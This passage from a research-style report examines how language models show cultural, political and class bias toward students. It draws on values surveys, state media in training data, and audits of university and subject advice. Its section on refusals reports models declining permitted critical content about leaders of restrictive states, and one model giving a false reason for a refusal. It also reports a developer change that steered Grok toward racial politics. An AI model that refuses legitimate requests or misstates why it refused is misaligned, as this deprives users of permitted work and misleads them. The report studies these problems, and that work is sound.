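$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ are the standard deviations of the answers across random seeds and across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. If the spread is 0.2 across seeds, 0.7 across wordings and 0.6 across models, the ratio is 1.5, so the noise is larger than the difference the question is supposed to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42%. For GPT-4o, it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

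The tone of the instruction also affected where models fell on the map. Replacing a neutral instruction with a friendly or combative one moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.11. Llama 3.1-8B would not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, would not answer questions about national pride. These are some of the questions that best distinguish countries, so models with stricter rules about sensitive topics may be impossible to place on the map.

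The 42% figure is a good reason to doubt that one model is more Dutch than another, but we can't infer much from it about whether models as a group lean West. The denominator of the ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though all the models were far from Jordan.

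Nguyen and Ahmad also suggest that the Western result may have more to do with the survey, which asked ten questions in English, than with training data. Other audits make this less likely. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a test of ten models with 63 questions in 11 languages. Changing the language or asking for a particular country's perspective shifted the answers, but the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever their developers were based. The lean therefore also appears with a longer questionnaire and in other languages, although it includes Japan as well as Western countries. Models might still show it only when they answer questionnaires.

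Comparing averages can also hide differences between a model's answers and a country's. If half of a country's people choose 1 on a four-point scale and the other half choose 4, while a model alternates between 2 and 3, both averages are 2.5, yet the model never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one pattern into the other. They divide it by the largest possible number of steps. In the example, every answer has to move one step out of a possible three, so the distance is 0.33.

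Czolgowski and Iyasele used this measure to compare an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with the survey answers of 63 demographic groups in the three countries. None of the models fitted its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, fitted China worst, with a distance of 0.436, but it was by far the smallest of the three, which may explain part of the poor fit. A model's origin might still matter in other kinds of work, since *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot had distinct cultural outlooks.

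### Individualism in advice

Students are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to leave a degree their parents chose than to ask it to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma and nine others to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others included an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and a family that considers therapy shameful.

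The imaginary users came from ten countries. For the United States, each dilemma appeared once, in English. For each of the other nine countries, it appeared in the local language alone, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1, strongly collectivist (putting family and community first), to 5, strongly individualist (putting personal wishes first). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an "anchor", a number from the World Values Survey meant to represent local opinion on the same topic.

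On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82), and negative only for Japan (−0.43). GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a gap of about 0.9, and Gemini's was about half as large. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models give Western, individualist advice to nearly everyone, but give Japanese users advice based on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

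The anchors can't support that conclusion, because at least two of the survey questions don't measure what the audit uses them for. The audit uses question 71 to measure attitudes to authority, but the question is about confidence in the government, according to the entry for the American survey in the International Household Survey Network's (IHSN) *World Values Survey* (2024). It uses question 75 to measure attitudes to gender, but that question is about confidence in universities, according to the entry for the German survey in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). These two questions provide the anchors for four of the ten dilemmas. The largest gap for any topic, +1.85 for women's careers after marriage, therefore compares career advice with trust in universities.

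The anchor values are also odd. Japan's is 5.00, the top of the scale, for four dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata explains that a country gets this value when its average answer reaches the end of the survey's scale, but an average can reach the end only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. With Japan's anchor at 5.00, no advice on those dilemmas could count as more individualist than Japan. Nigeria's anchors for the same four are 1.00 or 1.09, so almost any advice would count as too individualist there. The anchors therefore create part of the contrast between the two countries.

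The scores before subtraction are more informative. When an English prompt named the user's country, the average ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, with Nigeria at 3.78 and Japan at 3.50. A score of 3 is neutral, so the advice leaned individualist for almost every country. The advice also changed when the prompt stated the user's background. Adding "I am from China" to a Chinese prompt lowered the average from 3.95 to 3.50, and a similar sentence lowered it for seven of the nine countries where Jeripity Venkata tested this.

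Even these scores may partly reflect something other than culture. The two scoring models agreed only moderately with each other, and both knew which country the user came from. The dilemmas also reveal what the user wants. The student hates the degree, the wife does not want to leave her job, and the person with anxiety feels they need the help that a doctor has already recommended. A sycophantic model would support the user in each case and so appear individualist. An auditor could distinguish sycophancy from individualism by reversing the roles, for example with a wife who wants to stay at home and a husband who insists that she keep her career.

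Another audit, *Whose Norms?* (2026), found that a model may favour individual choice for some countries and tradition for others. Each test item set a local norm against a person's own preference. A Llama model favoured the preference most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. It favoured the local norm most often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. A student in Dhaka might therefore hear more about duty than a student in Sydney with the same problem, and would have little reason to suspect the difference.

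### Which countries come up when nobody names one

A model can draw its examples from one part of the world and its values from another. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions on topics from food and festivals to protests and film, and translated them into 24 languages. A typical prompt was "What values shape family life {in region/place}? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." They sent the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and had another model identify the countries in each answer. In a check of 264 items, 98% of its labels were correct.

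The language of the prompt had the strongest effect. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the answers were about countries where that language is official. Among other countries, Japan was the most common for five models, the United States was the most common for GPT-4o-mini and Command R, and the two tied for Gemini. India, China and France came next but appeared much less often.

The title of the study is a little misleading, because Japan accounts for only about one mention per 19 answers overall. In English, however, it came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers. That is about 27%, nearly as much as all the countries where English is official put together. The pattern was very different in languages with less text online:

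| Prompt language | Answers about countries where it is official | Mentions of Japan | Average number of different places named by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 157 |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 146 |
| Spanish | 66% | 843 | 136 |
| Basque | 78% | 132 | 68 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 41 |

The range of places was generally wider in languages with more web text. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the languages in the same order.

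These results complicate the claim that models have a Western bias. If models preferred the West, English prompts should have produced mainly American and British examples, and Assamese prompts should have produced more of them than they did. Students who ask in English get examples from more countries, although a large share are from Japan. Those who ask in Assamese mostly read about India, which may be more relevant to them but offers fewer outside alternatives. The count also can't show whether "local" answers are really local. An answer about a festival in Seville would count as local to a question asked in Basque, because Basque has official status in Spain.

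A Japanese example also does not guarantee a Japanese point of view. A student who asks about school customs might be told that pupils clean their own classrooms, a common topic in English-language articles about Japan. The answer would count as Japanese even if the model had learned it entirely from American writers.

Two other studies also show that the default depends on the task, although African countries did badly in both. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) reports that when models had to match universally true statements to a country, they picked the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models had to choose a successful country and write about it. Asian countries made up 57% to 100% of choices, depending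 on the model, compared with 47% for people. About 8% of people chose an African country, but only one model ever did.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined the stage of training at which the concentration grows. They compared models before and after post-training, using English prompts only, and measured normalised entropy, which is 1 when answers are spread evenly over the places named and 0 when they all name the same place. Entropy fell after post-training in seven of eight models. For OLMo 2-7B, whose developers also released an intermediate version, it was 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning (the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers) and 0.64 at the end of post-training. The number of different places the model named rose from 102 to 151 during fine-tuning, even though its answers became more concentrated on a few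 of them.

This suggests that fine-tuning is the main cause, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had to rephrase the prompts for this part of the study because a pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions. The prompts also required every model to choose one place. In an ordinary conversation, the same model's response might describe several countries or include a question about where the student lives.

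### Not knowing a culture and not mentioning it

A model may leave out a country's customs because it lacks information about them, or because it has the information but outputs something else. Knowledge tests can detect the first problem. *CulturalBench* (2024), for example, has 1,696 multiple-choice questions about customs in different countries. Its harder version splits each question into four true-or-false statements and gives credit only if the model labels all four correctly. This reduces the success rate of random guessing from 25% to about 6%.

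Multiple-choice questions only require a model to recognise the right answer, but *CUS-QA* (2025) asks open-ended questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. The best models answered just over 40% of the text questions correctly and fewer than 30% of the questions about images. Models have since improved, so current scores may well be higher. The tested models sometimes did better in English than in the local language. In those cases, they had learned the fact but couldn't produce it in the language a local pupil would use.

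Researchers can look for the second problem by removing the country's name. *DiSCo* (2026) rewrote 393 questions about particular countries in a general form, such as "What do pre-school kids typically eat?" A model can't answer this by recalling a fact about one country, so its choice shows what it treats as typical. A model might describe Ukrainian school lunches accurately when asked about Ukraine but still describe American ones when no country is named.

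*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models can often work out a user's culture from details in the conversation but still not use it in their answers. A model that scores well on a test of cultural knowledge may therefore not offer that knowledge to students who don't think to ask for it.

### What audits leave out about learners

A model that perfectly matched the average opinion in a country, which many value audits treat as the target, could be a poor adviser. Suppose most people in a young woman's country think wives should give up their careers. A model that matched this opinion would repeat what her neighbours already tell her. If autonomy requires an adequate range of options, she might be better off with a model that disagrees with her neighbours, as long as it explains their reasons fairly.

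National averages also hide the many cultures within a country, and audits can only cover languages that researchers can write and check questions in. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared how widely people use 7,613 living languages with how often the languages appear online. They classed 27% as stronger than the median language in daily life but weaker than it online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but far less online text than that number would suggest, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence. An audit in 24 languages gives almost no evidence about what a model offers students who think and talk in other languages.

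The answer format also matters, because a survey requires a model to give one number, while a model working as a tutor can write several paragraphs and present more than one view. A model that rates the justifiability of abortion 10 out of 10 might still write a balanced essay about it. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that answers to a values survey predict how a model behaves in everyday conversations.

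Above all, no student reads the answers in an audit, so an audit can't show how students would respond to them. A student in Lagos who receives individualist career advice may already agree with it, dismiss it as foreign, or discuss it with an aunt who disagrees.

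## Evidence tracing slanted answers to training data

A values audit can show that a model's answers lean in some direction, but it can't show why. One possible cause is that governments control much of the text that models learn from. If so, a state could influence the answers that students get from a chatbot without owning the chatbot or asking its developer for anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in the journal Nature, looked for this influence in six studies:

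1. They searched an open training collection for text that the Chinese state had written or selected.
2. They tested whether commercial models had memorised such text.
3. They trained a small model on it to see whether the model's answers changed.
4. They asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English.
5. They did this again with questions that real people had asked.
6. They compared 37 other countries with more and less press freedom.

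Only the training experiment changed what a model learned from, so only it can show directly that training data cause a slant. Changing the language of a question also causes the answer to change, but this doesn't show why. The search and the memorisation test show that models probably learned from state media, but not that this affected their answers. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another explanation, but argue that state influence on training data best fits all six.

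### State media in the training data

For the search, Waight and colleagues compared two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media with the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed a script from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

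They detected copying by counting the five-word sequences that two documents share:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times that sequence $i$ occurs in each document. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences, none repeated, and have 20 in common, the similarity is $20/(10 \times 10) = 0.2$. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold; one judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

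More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. The matched documents outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio somewhat understates how much Wikipedia text is in the data, because other websites copy it too. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

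Most matched documents shared only some passages with state media, and many were web pages that combined unrelated items, so a match doesn't mean that the whole document is propaganda.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from other Chinese web pages. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data. But a model could reproduce a party slogan and still give a critical answer about the party.

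### Changing what a model learns from

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media change a model's answers using Llama 2, an older open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics from the same years, or web text without state-coordinated media. Every version then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

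After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other state-controlled news had a weaker effect, and the web text had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country, but after training on 64,000 ordinary web documents, it still called China autocratic.

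The 80% figure counts a slightly more favourable answer the same as one that reverses the original, so the effect is less dramatic than the figure suggests. The difference between the three sets is better evidence. Even ordinary Chinese web text made the answers somewhat more favourable, so models might answer more favourably about China in Chinese without any scripted news. But the scripted articles had a larger effect than other news about similar events, which suggests that the state's wording itself matters.

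An anonymous reviewer for Nature objected that commercial developers mix state media with far more neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues admit that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They also added the state media late in the model's training, when documents tend to have more influence. The experiment shows that state media can slant a model's answers, but not how much they slant the answers of the chatbots that students use.

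### The same question in two languages

In the training experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese and spread mostly to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If Chinese state media have also influenced commercial models, those models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants couldn't tell which question had been asked in Chinese. UC San Diego reported that the answer to the Chinese-language question was the more favourable one 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only about half the time for other questions.

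Larger models showed the same pattern when they judged their own answers. GPT-4o picked its answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 84% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 88% of the time. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This also fits the training-data explanation, since Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments.

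Researchers' questions may not resemble those people normally ask. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

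Conversations in WildChat also suggest how slanted answers could affect schoolwork. In a sample of 98 Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to write something new, such as a school essay or a work document, and 29 with a request for information or an opinion. A slant could therefore end up in a student's homework. However, WildChat's users may not be typical, and only about 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations concerned Chinese politics.

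Two students in the same class could get different answers from ChatGPT about whether China is a democracy if one asks in English and the other in Chinese. When researchers tried both languages, the English answer was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while the Chinese answer was that it depends on how you define "democracy", according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

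The Chinese answer isn't obviously worse, since people do define democracy differently and a good essay might discuss this. But the student who gets it can't see that the Chinese government promotes one of these definitions, or that a classmate got a different answer. The student who asked in English may not realise that anyone disputes the definition, and can't see whose opinions "generally considered" refers to. Neither student can tell how much of the difference comes from state media, from what Chinese speakers sincerely believe, or from post-training. Even access to the training data might not help much, because only 12% of the matched documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website.

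A bilingual student could discover the difference in a minute by asking the same question in both languages. This would show that the answer depends on the language, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

### Other countries and newer models

If state control of the media slants LLMs, the same slant should appear outside China too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam for Vietnamese and Sweden for Swedish. This makes it more likely that most text in the language comes from that country. They asked four models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the local language.

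The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers differed little, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It did not generally appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so a more positive tone in some languages can't fully explain it.

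Press freedom is correlated with many other things, though. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer or publish less online, and many of their citizens may sincerely support the government. People may also avoid criticising it out of fear, in which case the state is shaping the training data without writing any of it.

By the time the paper came out in May 2026, the companies had retired most of the models it tested, so Waight and colleagues reran the studies on newer ones. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. On the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. This is very strong, since at −1 every country would lie exactly on a falling line, but it doesn't measure how large the differences between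 answers are.

Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was very favourable in both languages, and some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

The newer models completed state-media phrases much more often than the older ones had. However, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website.

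The old and new rates are therefore not strictly comparable. The comparison with ordinary web text is fairer, and the newer models still completed state-media phrases at least as often as typical phrases from other Chinese pages.

### Refusals to criticise leaders

In July 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots are less willing to criticise the leaders of restrictive states. They were covering *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies with questions about ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

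Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material: a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick. Others asked for opinions or for content about violence. Each prompt named a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole, and the Board sent it five times. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The models differed greatly:

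| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The percentages for all ten models together give an odds ratio of about 3.2, meaning the odds of a refusal were about three times as high for the restrictive places. The Board's statistical analysis, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, gives a ratio of 8.6. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.10).

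These refusals could come from training data. A model trained on many reports of people imprisoned for insulting Thailand's king might associate criticism of him with crime or danger. But Chinese state media are a less likely explanation here than in the language comparisons, because the Board asked all its questions in English.

Post-training and legal caution probably explain more than training data does. Gemini 3 Pro often refused requests about restrictive places while Gemini 3 Flash never did, although two models from the same company probably share much of their training data. In almost all the requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned legal penalties or laws against insulting royalty. But a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its answer.

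Answers to the opinion questions also suggest caution. When the models took a side, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, which is the opposite of what state propaganda would encourage. They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to join a protest against these governments. But 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of similar answers about permissive places.

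Law alone doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China. The Board could not determine the causes, but suggests that training data may explain the weaker differences and post-training may explain the more consistent ones.

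A refusal is easier to notice than a slanted summary, and a student in Brisbane who is refused a limerick about the Thai king can write one without help. But the explanation given for a refusal may still mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it doesn't make them for any political figure in any country, yet it made flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles every time. A student who saw only the refusal would think the rule applied equally to everyone.

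The Board sent its prompts directly to the underlying models and turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. The chatbots that students use add their own instructions and filters, so their refusal rates may differ.

### Deliberate steering

Waight and colleagues have found no evidence that governments used their media to influence LLMs on purpose, but expect that some will try. Developers can steer a model much more directly. In May 2025, two months before the antisemitic posts, xAI admitted that a change to Grok's software, which it called unauthorised, had steered Grok towards racial politics in South Africa. Grok had written about a supposed "white genocide" there.

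In another case, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. People noticed both problems because the results were so strange. A hidden instruction to attribute every strike to low pay would attract much less attention, because each answer would look reasonable.

DeepSeek operates under Chinese regulation, so state control is hard to separate from the developer's own choices. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions about it, in both languages. GPT-4o judged the comparison, which included its own answers, but the Oversight Board's results also show R1 favouring China. Of the opinions R1 gave about China's authorities, 84% were favourable, compared with 2% for Turkey's, so the model does not favour every government.

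A company's own tests of political bias may miss differences between languages. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026). A test in one language can't detect whether a model treats the same government differently in another.

Chatbots that search the web can also draw on state media after training. FDD (2026), a report from an American think tank, argues that they often send users to state media because it is free to read, while many Western news organisations charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. Students have a better chance of noticing this influence than the influence of training data, because the chatbot normally links to its sources and students can look up who owns a news site.

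In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly build "ideologically motivated distortions" into factual answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the concern about such distortions speculative but describes the refusals that the Oversight Board measured as a real problem.

### National narratives in English

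English-language sources could have a similar influence. The blog flyingpenguin argues that American textbooks, monuments and leading newspapers have spread a false story about George Washington so widely that models now repeat it. The comparison with China is partly fair because a story can dominate the training data without government direction. But English-language writers can publish objections more freely, and models can learn from those too.

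Researchers have done much less to measure whether models favour the United States or Britain when answering in English. The comparison of 37 countries couldn't include either country because English speakers live in so many places. Waight and colleagues asked about both countries in Chinese and English, and found that neither language clearly tended to produce more favourable answers. This is some evidence against a patriotic slant that appears only in English, but it can't rule out one that appears in every language, which is quite possible because English text dominates most training data.

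Vaccination advice shows that American information can spread in this way. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries for the age at which children should receive a particular vaccine dose. They then asked three models, in each country's main language, for the right age. The models most often gave the American recommendation, whatever the language.

For the 487 recommendations that differ from American ones, they estimated that GPT-4o would give the national recommendation only 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for a country with 98%. The American schedule isn't propaganda and may be medically sound, but a student in Croatia who asks in Croatian could still present American advice as Croatian in a health class, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake.

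## Tests of models as tutors, markers and advisers

A chatbot's answer can depend on who is asking as well as on the language of the question. Suppose two final-year students ask where to apply for a master's degree, and one says their family is wealthy while the other says theirs is poor. If only the first student's list includes Oxford, the model has narrowed the second student's options before they begin to choose.

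Researchers can detect this with paired profiles. They keep the request the same, change only the description of the student, such as nationality, class, gender or race, and compare the replies. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring do much the same when they send employers identical CVs under different names. The basic measure is

$$\Delta = \bar{x}_{\text{profile}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}$$

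Here $\bar{x}_{\text{profile}}$ is the average score of replies about one kind of student, and $\bar{x}_{\text{control}}$ is the average when the prompt refers only to "a student". If replies about low-income students average 2.4 out of 4 and the control averages 3.0, then $\Delta$ is −0.6. As with the values surveys, researchers need many repeats or many versions of a request to tell a real gap from chance.

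### Which universities a student hears about

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, combined 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes into 360 simulated students. Each was a final-year undergraduate who asked for three universities, with master's programmes, that offered "a good chance of acceptance". The researchers sent every request ten times to each of three small open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

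The reputation score depends on a university's place $R$ in the QS World University Rankings:

$$\text{Reputation} = \frac{1200 - R}{1200 - 1}$$

The top university scores 1, the 600th scores about 0.5, and any university that is unranked or below 1,200th scores 0. All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students:

| Model | High-class profiles | Moderate-class profiles | Low-class profiles |
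|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Mistral's score fell by 41% from the richest profiles to the poorest. If every university had been ranked, this would be like moving from about 44th place to about 513th. But the poorest profiles would also average 0.57 if six in ten of their recommendations were as prestigious as those for rich students and the rest were unranked universities. Many poorer students would then still hear about a famous university.

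The accessibility score is much less useful. It falls with the distance $d$ in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's:

$$\text{Accessibility} = e^{-\lambda d}$$

Shailya and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 for high-class profiles, 0.0005 for moderate-class and 0.001 for low-class. A university 6,000 km away therefore scores 0.55 for a high-class profile and 0.002 for a low-class one, regardless of its fees or scholarships. The published results also don't fit the formula. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a high-class profile can't score below about 0.135, yet Gemma's average for these profiles is 0.125. The reputation scores are better evidence of a class gap.

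Universities in the United States and the United Kingdom made up 52% to 80% of each model's recommendations, although the two countries have only about 19% of the universities in the ranking. Gemma named 96 different universities, Mistral 229 and Llama 481. Llama recommended only one of the 46 Indian universities in the ranking, and the other two models recommended none. When the prompt gave only an Indian nationality, Gemma suggested Oxford most often.

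A student could try to correct this by asking for universities near home. When Shailya and colleagues added such a request, average reputation fell for every model, and India and Brazil still scored zero for representation. Llama's scores for Germany, Italy and Japan also dropped to zero, although the profiles included students from all three countries. A model seems unlikely to stop recommending German universities to Germans who want to stay near home, so the scoring may have missed some names.

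### Which subjects a student hears about

The programmes that the same models suggested also varied with the student's gender. When the prompt gave only a gender, Llama's most common suggestion was computer science for men, data science for women and gender studies for transgender students. Even when the prompt included an engineering background, a distinction and excellent internships, women and transgender students still got many suggestions in social policy.

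An earlier study looked at undergraduate subjects. Zheng (2024), in *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of Californian school leavers with a science test result, gender, race and economic status, and asked for ten majors in order. Zheng then scored how prominent science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were in each list:

$$\text{STEM score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} W_j I_j$$

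$I_j$ is 1 if the major in place $j$ is a STEM subject and 0 otherwise. The weight $W_j$ falls by one per place, from 10 for first to 1 for tenth. For students at the 50th percentile, the average score was 0.98 for men, 0.77 for women and 0.51 for LGBTQ+ students. Asian students with average results scored about three times as high as African American students with the same results.

Zheng interprets the first of these gaps as LGBTQ+ students having half the chance of a STEM recommendation, but the score reflects where STEM subjects rank in the list, not the chance that one appears. A list with one STEM subject in first place scores 1.0, and a list with the same subject in sixth place scores 0.5, although both students would see the subject. The prompt also mentioned race when it described the model's expertise, which may have made the model more likely to use it. GPT-3.5 is also now several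 generations old.

### Tailoring or gatekeeping

Some of these differences could be good advice, so models should not give everyone the same list. A student with little money needs to know what a course costs, and a counsellor who ignored this would be doing a bad job.

We can say that a model tailors its advice when it responds to a circumstance that matters for the request, and acts as a gatekeeper when it uses the student's background to decide what they won't hear about. Three versions of a paired request can help to separate the two:

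1. Describe only the students' backgrounds and measure the gap between the replies.
2. Give both students the same evidence of ability, such as identical grades. If the gap closes, the model was guessing at ability from background.
3. Remove the practical obstacle, for instance by adding that a scholarship will cover all costs. If the gap closes only at this point, the model was responding to money.

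If a gap remains in all three versions, it comes from the label itself. Even a model that responds only to money can act as a gatekeeper if it leaves out expensive options without saying so. A tailored reply to the poorer student would include Oxford, give the cost, mention scholarships and add some cheaper universities, so the student could decide whether applying was worth the effort.

The first two steps appear in a much larger test of newer models. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) told six models, including GPT-5.2, to act as experienced school counsellors. The models read 900 short case descriptions, each with 14 different labels and a control, and gave 243,000 answers to four-option multiple-choice questions.

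Class had the most consistent effect. The models predicted each pupil's path after school on a scale from 1 to 4, running from service work to a professional career. When the descriptions gave only a class label, low-income pupils scored 0.59 points below the control and affluent pupils 0.39 above it. When the descriptions also included average grades and attendance, the average size of $\Delta$ across the class labels fell from 0.31 to 0.08.

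Good attendance doesn't make university any cheaper, so if the models had been responding to money, most of the gap should have remained. They seem instead to have been inferring ability. Average grades may also have pushed all the answers towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink any gap. Either way, a pupil who asks for advice without mentioning grades gets an answer based on inferred ability.

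Race had less predictable effects. Given only a label, the models rated Asian and African American girls above the control in college counselling, by 0.36 and 0.37 points, but rated Hispanic boys below it when selecting pupils for gifted programmes. When a description was vague and negative, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. Post-training that discourages harsh judgements about particular groups could explain this, but the test can't show whether it does.

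Suggesting social policy to women with engineering backgrounds fails the second step, because the prompt had already described the women's records. No obvious practical obstacle explains these suggestions either.

### Easier explanations for some students

A tutor can also narrow what a student learns by oversimplifying explanations. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models using 27 student characteristics, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled", and more than 17,000 explanations of topics from mathematics to politics. The models chose the most suitable of several ready-made explanations in one task and wrote their own in the other.

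They measured the difficulty of the written explanations by averaging three readability formulas, which estimate the American school grade needed to understand a text. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is

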